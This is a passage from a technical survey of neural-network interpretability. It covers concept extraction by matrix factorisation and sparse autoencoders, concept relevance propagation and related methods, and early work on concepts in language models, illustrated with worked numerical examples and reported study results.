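Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE and its successors all solve versions of one problem. Put the activation vectors of $n$ images in the rows of a matrix $A$, and approximate it by a product:

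$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of $V$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ tells how much of each concept one image contains. The methods minimise the squared error under different constraints:

| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Every image has exactly one concept |
| Principal components | The directions are perpendicular | Smallest error, but values can be negative |
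| Non-negative factorisation | No negative numbers in $U$ or $V$ | Concepts can only add up |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes $U$ from $A$, with few non-zero entries per row | Few concepts per image, from a large set |

A small case can be worked out by hand. Suppose four image crops produce these activations in three units:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\ 0&1&2\\ 2&2&2\\ 4&3&2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&1\\ 2&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0\\ 0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

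The third row of $A$ is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first plus the second, so the first two rows can serve as the concepts. If crop 1 shows fur and crop 2 shows grass, crop 3 contains both and crop 4 contains twice as much fur as grass. The middle unit responds to both concepts, but the factorisation still separates them. The zeros in the first two rows rule out any other non-negative solution with two concepts, apart from changes of order and scale.

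On the same matrix, k-means with two groups puts crop 4 in its own group and averages the other three, which mixes fur and grass. Principal components, computed without subtracting the mean, reproduce $A$ exactly, but their directions are about (0.70, 0.57, 0.44), a blend of fur and grass, and (0.59, −0.10, −0.80), roughly fur minus grass.

The same trade-offs appear in real networks. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found relative errors of 0.54 for principal components, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. When they repeated the extraction on different subsets of images, the results changed most for principal components (0.38, where 0 means no change), less for non-negative factorisation (0.14) and least for k-means (0.08). Non-negative factorisation is therefore a compromise, nearly as accurate as principal components and much more repeatable.

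### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) builds its method around this factorisation to show both what a network responds to and where. It uses the images that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, so that it can explain the network's mistakes too. It takes rectangular crops of these images, which avoids the artificial filling around ACE's segments. It then averages each unit's activations over positions and factorises the result.

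If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where its parts may still be separate. To measure importance, it multiplies each concept's values by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and observes the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

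which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every multiplier except $M_i$ is fixed. Unlike a TCAV score, it covers large changes and interactions between concepts. Deleting concepts in this order lowered the class score faster than deleting them in order of TCAV score. Finally, CRAFT computes how each concept's value depends on the pixels, which gives a separate attribution map for each concept. One network had labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The maps marked the ground as "dirt" and the astronaut's legs as "ski pants", both common in pictures of people with shovels.

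In the user study, people saw images with a network's predictions and explanations, then had to predict its answers on new images. The scores are their accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Fossil leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
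| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped a great deal on the first task, which used a biased classifier. It did only slightly better than the best attribution maps (1.13) on the leaf task. On the fox task, people given explanations from either concept method did worse than people given no explanation.

Splitting concepts into sub-concepts had a modest effect. Among 37 non-experts, accuracy at finding an intruder among five crops rose from 61% for concepts to 67% for sub-concepts. Among 36 experts it rose from 70% to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant. These figures are far below ACE's 99%, but the studies used different images and procedures, so the gap isn't evidence that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent.

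### More concepts than units

CRAFT looks for a small number of concepts in one class. Across all classes, superposition may let a layer represent more concepts than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in small networks that squeeze a list of concept values $c$ into fewer units and then try to recover them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations, here with $c$ for the concepts:

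$$x = Wc, \qquad c' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

The simplest case stores two concepts in one unit. With $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the unit's value is $x = c_1 - c_2$. If only the first concept is present, with value 1, then $x = 1$ and the output is correctly (1, 0). If only the second is present, then $x = -1$ and the output is correctly (0, 1). If both are present, they cancel and the output is wrongly (0, 0). When each concept independently occurs in 5% of inputs, both occur together in only 0.25%, so sharing the unit rarely causes this error. When each occurs in half of the inputs, the error occurs in 25%.

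In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks switched abruptly between giving a concept its own dimension and making it share one with other concepts. They arranged the concepts that shared dimensions in opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. According to the paper, it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

If superposition is common, principal components can't recover the concepts, because they provide at most one direction per unit. A method needs more directions than units. But then the same activation vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method also needs a rule for choosing one. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use sums with few terms, on the assumption that few concepts are present at once.

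### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. In the version that Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, used, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into concept values $z$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

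There are many more entries in $z$ than in $x$, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a concept direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the sum of the concept values, which pushes most of them to zero.

For the unit that stores two concepts, setting both the encoder weights and the decoder weights to (1, −1) separates the concepts. An activation of 2 gives $z = (2, 0)$, and an activation of −3 gives $z = (0, 3)$. The values (5, 3) would also decode to 2, but their penalty is $8\lambda$ instead of $2\lambda$. The penalty also makes the values slightly too small. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and decoder weights of fixed size, the loss for an activation of 2 is lowest at $z = (1.9, 0)$. A popular variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$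 largest values for each input.

Sparse autoencoders can train on hundreds of millions of activation vectors because their encoder is a single layer. Researchers first used them widely on language models and have since applied them to proteins and other data.

### What they recovered from images

Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 concepts on DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels. They then checked whether any single concept matched each object class in ADE20K, a collection of outlined photographs that the autoencoder had not been trained on. Average precision is 1 if the patches with the highest values all belong to the class:

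| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with a precision of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Improved sparse autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% |

Semi-non-negative factorisation allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the concept values. The improved autoencoder combines TopK with "Matryoshka" training, in which the first few concepts must rebuild the activations by themselves, then the first few hundred, and so on, which keeps the early ones general. Part of its advantage over the two factorisations may come from having far more concepts to choose from, but k-means also had 16,384 groups and did worst. The network also mattered, since the same procedure reached only 0.110 on an image network trained with captions.

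On photographs of fish, the concepts matched the outlines of ten body parts with a mean average precision of 0.543, with higher scores for common parts than rare ones. On *Heliconius* butterflies, where different species have evolved nearly identical wings, the researchers ranked concepts by how well they separated three pairs of lookalikes. For each pair, the top concept was a trait biologists already used to tell them apart, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. One of the researchers judged the matches. All these tests looked for known traits, and Beattie and colleagues leave the search for new ones to future work.

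Concepts found in other networks have been less clear-cut. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) expanded 768 units of an aircraft classifier into 8,192 concepts. Some matched airliner windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. Another responded mainly to rear landing gear, but only on Boeing 737s, and sometimes to the engines instead.

### Different runs, different concepts

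A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and a second run on the same activations can end with other directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by pairing the directions from two runs as well as possible and averaging their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. On DINOv2, an earlier version of the same image network, they found:

| Method | Variance explained | Similarity between runs |
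|---|---|---|
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Sparse autoencoder, ReLU | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Ordinary sparse autoencoders preserved more of the activations than the older factorisations but were much less repeatable. They also did no better in a test on collages of four objects, where the correct answers were known. The TopK sparse autoencoder identified the objects with 81% accuracy, compared with 83% for semi-non-negative factorisation.

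The last row shows the researchers' own design, which requires every direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations, represented by k-means centres. It found some unexpected concepts, including the shadows of dogs and one active for barbers but not for their customers. It also identified the objects in the collages with 94% accuracy.

Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) argued that the similarity between runs came from the starting point. Every archetypal run had begun with the same k-means centres as its directions, so the runs agreed perfectly before training. When they gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the same start, the average cosine distance between two runs was 0.068, compared with 0.243 for the archetypal design and 0.433 for an ordinary autoencoder with random starts. In a small language model, archetypal runs with random starts converged more slowly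 than ordinary ones. The image test used only photographs of rabbits, and neither test addressed the collage result. Still, the published similarity is no longer evidence that archetypal runs converge on the same concepts.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, traced part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate all the concept values in one step. They built artificial activations from known directions. With 3,072 true concepts, the values from a ReLU encoder had a correlation of 0.833 with the true ones. Searching for the best values for each input, with the same learned directions, raised the correlation to 0.975. With 12,288 concepts, the learned directions were mostly wrong, and searching for better values no longer helped.

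Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and runs this search throughout training. It also penalises similar directions that are active together. It recovered the artificial concepts almost perfectly. In CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 directions reappeared in other runs with a similarity above 0.7, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder. ConSDL had separate concepts for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, where the autoencoder had one for beer bottles. It improved on the best of the six existing designs by only 1.9% on average for directions, and by 13.3% for concept values. ConSDL takes longer to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small networks.

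Directions that change between runs are not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that these directions matter little individually but lie in small subspaces that reappear across runs. Each run divides those subspaces differently. A direction that repeats across runs can still be wrong, because two runs can produce the same error.

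### Do larger sets match human concepts better?

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared the concepts that sparse autoencoders learn with attributes that people had labelled, such as "striped belly" on a bird. An autoencoder may split one attribute over several concepts, so their procedure adds concepts to a group one at a time until the match with the labels stops improving. The group counts as active if any concept in it is active.

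They then generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. If the group represents stripes, it should switch on only when the stripes are present. On CLIP and DINOv2, larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these edits. With more concepts to choose from, the procedure finds more groups that respond to something that merely occurs alongside an attribute, such as a background common to striped birds. Klotz and colleagues recommend concept sets of moderate size. Choi and colleagues' finer concepts for beer may be just as real as the broad one, but a person checking for "beer bottle" has to find and combine several of them.

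## Concept relevance propagation: tracing one concept through one prediction (2022 to 2026)

An attribution map shows where in an image a network found evidence for its answer, and a unit's example images show what that unit can detect. Neither shows what the network detected at a given place in an image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrated this gap with photographs of birds. Ordinary maps marked the head or upper body almost regardless of the species, so a reader could not tell whether eye colour, beak shape or something else had mattered.

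Concept relevance propagation (CRP) splits an attribution map into separate maps for individual channels. It works on an already trained network and, unlike TCAV, needs no labelled examples of a concept.

### Dividing a score backwards

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts from the score of one class, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Each unit's or pixel's share is called its relevance.

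Suppose unit $j$ receives activations $a_i$ through weights $w_{ij}$. Each input contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the contributions add up to $z_j$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, LRP divides it in proportion to the contributions, and each input adds up what it receives:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

For example, if two inputs contribute 4 and −1, then $z_j = 3$. If $R_j = 6$, the inputs receive relevances of 8 and −2. The negative value means the second input counted against the output. Relevance passes back through a ReLU unchanged.

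The total stays the same from layer to layer, because the fractions for each unit add up to one:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j \cdot \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j \cdot 1$$

The relevance values of all pixels therefore add up to the class score, apart from any share that goes to bias terms, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Relevance divides up the score the network produced, whereas a TCAV score uses slopes, which describe the effect of small changes.

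### Keeping one channel

An ordinary LRP pass sends the relevance of all channels back together, so their maps overlap in the final picture. CRP adds one step. The user picks a set of channels $\theta_l$ in layer $l$, and the method sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero before continuing:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \mathbb{1}[j \in \theta_l] \cdot R_j$$

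The network's activations and its prediction stay the same, since the mask applies only on the way back.

Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and three channels that respond to fur, eyes and snouts have relevances of 6, 3 and 1. If the user keeps only the fur channel and propagates its relevance back to the pixels, the resulting map sums to 6. The maps for the other two channels sum to 3 and 1. Adding the three maps pixel by pixel gives the ordinary LRP map.

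These sums can show that a concept matters more than its brightness in the ordinary map suggests. In a dog photograph that Achtibat and colleagues analysed, fur was more relevant than the eye, although the eye stood out more in the ordinary map. If the fur's 6 units are spread evenly over 600 pixels and the eye's 3 units over 30, each fur pixel gets 0.01 and each eye pixel gets 0.1, so the eye looks ten times as bright.

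Users can also set conditions in several layers. Channels chosen in the same layer are combined with a logical OR, and choices in different layers with an AND. For example, choosing "dog" at the output and "fur" in an earlier layer gives the part of the dog score that passed through the fur channel.

A channel's relevance can differ from the amount the score would fall if the channel were removed. Suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$, with $h_1 = 6$ and $h_2 = 4$. The score is then 2, and LRP assigns 6 to the first channel and −4 to the second. Removing the first channel lowers the score by only 2, to 0.

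### Choosing example images by relevance

A channel's map doesn't show what the channel represents, so researchers usually look at the images that activate it most. But later layers may not use those activations. Relevance maximisation (RelMax) instead ranks images by the channel's relevance to a class, using either the sum over all positions or the maximum.

Ranking images by activation can give a different order from ranking them by relevance, as a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows. Image A gives $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 6$, so the output is zero and neither input receives any relevance. Image B gives $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the output is 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, $x_1$ receives 3. Ranking by activation therefore selects image A to represent $x_1$, while ranking by relevance selects image B.

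Achtibat and colleagues found such differences in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The images that most activated one channel showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. The channel was most relevant to the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile, which suggests that the network uses it mainly for grey objects and scaly textures. The channel had the second-highest relevance in its layer for the top alligator photograph, but ranked only 27th for the ambulance photograph that activated it most.

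In a bird classifier, two channels in the first layer both activated strongly on green, but the network used one of them to detect yellow. RelMax was also less sensitive to how a channel's values are combined across positions. For one VGG-16 channel, ranking images by their single strongest activation selected mostly long-haired dog legs, while ranking by total activation selected scenes at sea, as did both versions of RelMax.

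However, the ranking depends on LRP's definition of relevance, so the examples aren't independent evidence that the definition is right. The ranking also favours images the network classifies confidently, because relevance starts from the output score. Achtibat and colleagues suggest viewing both sets of examples, since those ranked by activation show what a channel can respond to and those ranked by relevance show what the network uses it for.

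### The Northern Flicker

The main example in the paper is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, that a ResNet-34 classified correctly. The ordinary map highlighted the black eye and a red stripe on the head. CRP showed that a channel for dots on the torso was the most relevant, and that other relevant channels responded to smaller dots, red spots, black eyes and long stripes. The researchers named the channels after looking at the RelMax images. At first, those images showed only whole birds with several features in common, so the researchers added ImageNet photographs of other objects to make the shared feature easier to spot.

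They also divided the photograph into segments and coloured each by its most relevant channel, with a second colour for the next most relevant. In this "concept atlas", the red-spot channel ranked second in part of the tail, where the bird has an easily missed red stripe.

CRP can also divide a channel's relevance among the channels of the layer below, by adding up the relevance that passes to each one over all positions. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, VGG-16 used a channel that the researchers called "animal on branch". Its relevance came largely from lower channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. The resulting graph of linked channels applies only to that photograph, and the same channel could draw on fur instead of feathers in another. Tracing the graph further down requires a separate backward pass for each selected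 channel, because a single pass would mix their contributions.

### A watermark shared by many classes

CRP can reveal misleading cues in the training data. For a photograph of a safe, the attribution map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, which contained a faint watermark. The researchers added up each channel's relevance within that band. The channels with the highest totals seemed to detect thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs, judging by the images that activated them most, but their RelMax images showed mostly written characters.

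Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band, one after another. The network became less confident but could still identify the safe, so the watermark had contributed to the prediction but wasn't essential. They then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was highly relevant, and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers, so deleting it to stop the network from using the watermark could harm correct predictions.

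In a second test, a VGG-16 trained to classify skin lesions had channels for the coloured plasters that appear in many of the photographs. The researchers copied the activations of a plaster into 160 images without one, and the average score for a harmless kind of mole rose. In 25 images that did contain a plaster, they replaced its activations with those of plain skin, and the score fell. The diagnosis changed in some images. This is stronger evidence than a relevance score that the model uses plasters, because the researchers changed the activations and measured the effect.

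### Similar channels with different roles

Several channels may respond to the same thing, so a user could merge them into one concept. To find candidates, Achtibat and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the activation maps of pairs of channels on the channels' example images. One group in VGG-16 contained four channels for buttons and keys.

All four channels were active on both remote controls and laptops, but their relevance differed. Two channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for rectangular keys did the reverse. The fourth had little relevance to either class and mattered mainly for typewriter keyboards. Merging the channels because they activate together would have hidden a distinction that the network uses.

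Achtibat and colleagues also applied CRP to heartbeat recordings from 47 people. A small convolutional network sorted single beats into five types with an average accuracy of 89%, compared with 93.4% for a deeper network in earlier work. Channels in such a network respond to short stretches of a signal, so the examples are pieces of a curve instead of images. For a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers, the most relevant channels matched the steep drop in the signal and the rebound after it. The channel with the highest average relevance for this type had only 4.4% of the total relevance in the example. This shows that CRP can run on data other than images, but not that doctors would learn anything from it.

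### How many channels a reader needs

A layer can have hundreds of channels, too many for a person to examine for every prediction. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by relevance for each of 250 random images. On average, it took 58 channels to reach 85% of the accumulated relevance and 100 to reach 95%.

Far fewer channels were decisive. Switching off the 14 most relevant lowered the network's confidence by 85%, and switching off 20 lowered it by 95%. When the researchers started with the least relevant channels, they could switch off 508 of the 512 before confidence fell as far. This is partly because some channels have negative relevance, meaning they count against the answer, so removing them makes the network more confident. Even so, the gap between the two orders is good evidence that the ranking reflects which channels the network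 uses. The test covered only predictions with a probability above 50%.

The choice of layer also matters. In a ResNet-34, where connections let information skip some layers, one layer carried more than 50% of the relevance on average and another carried less than 1%. Switching off every channel in the less relevant layer left the network's confidence above 80%.

### The border study

To test whether people can use these explanations, Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16. For the first, they drew a thick black border around training images from only 30 classes, so the border was a clue to the class. For the second, they drew a border around every image, so it gave no clue. Cropping out the border lowered the first network's score by 31.2% on average for the images in the study, and the second network's by 0.3%.

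The researchers recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each one of five kinds of explanation, with 25 people per method. Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and answered yes or no to whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
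|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with RelMax examples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that averages gradients over several versions of the input. People who used it did barely better than guessing but were the most confident, much like the people who misread attribution maps in the TCAV caption experiment. Participants who used CRP recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it did not. However, they rated CRP the least clear, perhaps because it gave them much more to look at.

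The advantage in accuracy is large, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the CRP group saw a suggested text label for each concept. MILAN, which describes units in ordinary words, produced the labels, and the researchers edited some of them. A label that mentioned a dark frame would almost have answered the question. A group with attribution maps and the same kind of labels, or with CRP but no labels, would have shown how much the labels contributed. The participants also knew which cue to look for, as the researchers point out, whereas an auditor usually does not.

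### Channels, names and propagation rules

CRP treats each channel as one concept by default. This can fail when a channel is polysemantic, like the one that responds to both cars and reptiles, because a single relevance score covers everything the channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues accept that several channels may share a concept. Their mask can keep a group of channels, but someone has to choose the group. They also found that concepts were more distinct in VGG networks than in ResNets.

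The concept names depend on human interpretation. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the face, but the researchers could not tell what each one detected there. They also say that some example images misled them until they masked out the irrelevant parts. The names can also be unstable. The heartbeat study describes the same channel in one passage as detecting a high peak followed by a valley, and in another as detecting a low, rising signal.

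The relevance scores themselves depend on a choice of rule. The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions almost cancel. If they are 4 and −3.9, they add up to 0.1, and a relevance of 6 turns into 240 and −234. Researchers therefore use variants, often different ones in different layers. Applied to the earlier example, with contributions of 4 and −1 and a relevance of 6, the three rules in the paper give these results:

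| Rule | Where Achtibat and colleagues used it | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule with a small constant for stability | Fully connected layers | about 8 | about −2 |
| Positive contributions only | Most convolutional layers | 6 | 0 |
| Equal shares | First convolutional layer | 3 | 3 |

All three rules keep the total at about 6, so conservation cannot show which division is right. The last rule, which is meant to make the map smoother, ignores the weights and activations. The switching-off experiment supports the channel ranking that this combination of rules produces, but it does not test the exact percentages or the finer details of the pixel maps.

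### Relevant subspaces instead of channels

If a concept is spread over several channels, a method can search for better directions. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, rotate a layer's activations so that each concept gets its own subspace, a set of one or more perpendicular directions. They insert an extra step that rotates the activation vector $a$ and immediately rotates it back, which leaves the prediction unchanged. In between, the matrix $U_k$ extracts the part of $a$ that belongs to subspace $k$. The relevance of that part is

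$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c), \qquad c_j = \frac{R_j}{a_j},$$

where $c$ describes how strongly the output responds to each unit. For inactive units, $c_j$ is zero.

Suppose two channels both have an activation of 2 and a relevance of 2, so $a = (2, 2)$ and $c = (1, 1)$. The relevance along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is $2\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 4$, and the relevance along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ is zero. CRP would report two channels with equal relevance, but after the rotation, a single direction accounts for all of it.

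Chormai and colleagues propose two ways to learn the rotation. The first, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the one subspace with the highest average relevance. For a single direction $u$, this means maximising $\mathbb{E}[(u^\top a)(u^\top c)]$. If $c$ equalled $a$, this would be principal component analysis (PCA) without subtracting the mean. Unlike PCA, PRCA ignores directions in which activations vary a lot without affecting the output. The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), learns several relevant subspaces at once. In VGG-16, four subspaces split the evidence for "basketball" into the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

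Chormai and colleagues report that their subspaces separated visual patterns more clearly than the alternatives they tested. The researchers also used the subspaces to remove misleading cues and to study how a network distinguishes butterflies. Using subspaces avoids the assumption that channels and concepts match one to one, but a person still has to interpret the maps.

### Versions for transformers

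LRP needs additional rules for transformers, the design behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply activations by weights that the network recomputes for each input, and their normalisation layers rescale all activations together. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers but stopped at the attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, because it needed only their relevance. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of a 2022 version applied LRP rules in the attention blocks but not in the blocks of ordinary units between them.

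In 2024, several of the researchers behind CRP published an attention-aware version. As *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains, an efficient form of it needs only one backward pass,

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z,$$

where $z$ is the output score, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\widetilde{\nabla}_x$ is a gradient with modified rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers.

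*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) uses masks to separate the relevance that passes through important attention heads from the rest, which resembles CRP's conditional step. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the basic operations that software already records to compute gradients, aiming to cover any architecture. These methods extend the backward calculation to more networks, but they don't determine which units or directions in a transformer count as concepts.

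### Automatic descriptions and exact sums

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced SemanticLens, which addresses the reliance on people. It uses a multimodal foundation model, a large pretrained model that handles both images and text, to represent each neuron's meaning as a vector. Users can search the resulting database for a concept or compare neurons in different networks without inspecting each neuron. This makes large networks easier to survey, but the results depend on how well the foundation model represents the subject, and a neuron that responds to several things still gets a single vector.

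In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object both to treating channels as concepts and to estimating their importance after training. They instead build the concepts into the network by inserting a sparse autoencoder at an intermediate layer, so that the later layers receive only what the autoencoder rebuilds from its concept values.

The surrounding layers use B-cos units, which have no bias terms. With a weight vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1 and an input $x$, such a unit computes

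$$(\hat{w} \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat{w}, x)|^{B-1}.$$

For $B = 2$, $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, the same as a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0) would give for that input. A chain of such units also reduces to a single weighted sum for each input. FaCT can therefore write a class score as an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept value as an exact sum over pixels, without a propagation rule.

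Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 could be active at each position. Accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3% lower than with the original B-cos networks. To measure whether a concept marks similar things in different images, they used DINOv2 to compare the marked areas and subtracted the score for random areas. The resulting score averaged 0.37 for FaCT's concepts and 0.09 for the original networks' channels.

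In a study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels. Adding maps of where a concept occurred in each image raised ratings for early-layer concepts by about half a point on a five-point scale. The chart of this effect covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Some of these probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher with a second group of raters even without the maps.

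The researchers also deleted concepts in order of importance. Class scores fell faster when the researchers ranked them by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or the Sobol indices from CRAFT. In one early layer, deleting only a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy because those concepts contributed to every prediction. When the network mistook a basketball picture for volleyball, FaCT showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had supported both answers.

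FaCT can't explain an ordinary network without modifying it, because it needs B-cos layers and its inserted autoencoder slightly changes the predictions. Its concept weights also depend on the input, like the coefficients in self-explaining networks. The exact sum therefore describes how the score arose for one image, but removing a concept can change the weights on all the others.

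## Concepts in language models (2013 to 2026)

Concepts in a sentence can't be outlined the way objects in an image can, so researchers who study language models mostly look for directions in activation space that keep their meaning across words and sentences. The best-known early evidence for such directions dates from 2013, four years before Network Dissection.

### Arithmetic with word vectors

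A language model learns to predict text. Its first step is to replace each word with a vector, whose entries it learns during training. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that the difference between two such vectors often represents a relation between the words. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", they computed

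$$y = x_{\text{king}} - x_{\text{man}} + x_{\text{woman}}$$

and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to $y$. If "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 1), "king" is (3, 0) and "queen" is (3, 1), then $y$ is (3, 1), which is exactly "queen". Real word vectors have hundreds of entries and never fit this well. Still, the method answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", although the network had never trained on analogies.

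The search skips the three words in the question. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) showed that without this rule the nearest word is usually one of those three, often "king". A correct answer may therefore depend more on "queen" being close to "king" than on the difference between "man" and "woman".

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They reported that a single unit tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A linear classifier on the values of the network's units sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system.

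The classifier relied heavily on one unit. On another collection of film reviews, a cut-off on that unit's value gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network wrote reviews with praise, and when they fixed it at a negative value, it wrote complaints. This is causal evidence that the network uses the unit, similar to the evidence from switching on door units in an image generator. However, the paper showed sample texts and did not measure how often the change worked.

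A concept with its own readable unit can also be spread over many others, as sentiment was in this network. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing the sentiment unit barely affected a classifier's accuracy, and that 100 random units predicted sentiment better than it did.

### Probes for grammar

Most work on text between 2018 and 2021 used probes, and much of it was about grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's activations contain the whole structure of a sentence. In "the dog chased a cat", grammar links "the" to "dog", "dog" to "chased", "chased" to "cat" and "a" to "cat", so "the" and "cat" are three links apart. The probe learns one matrix $B$ for all sentences, such that the squared distance

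$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

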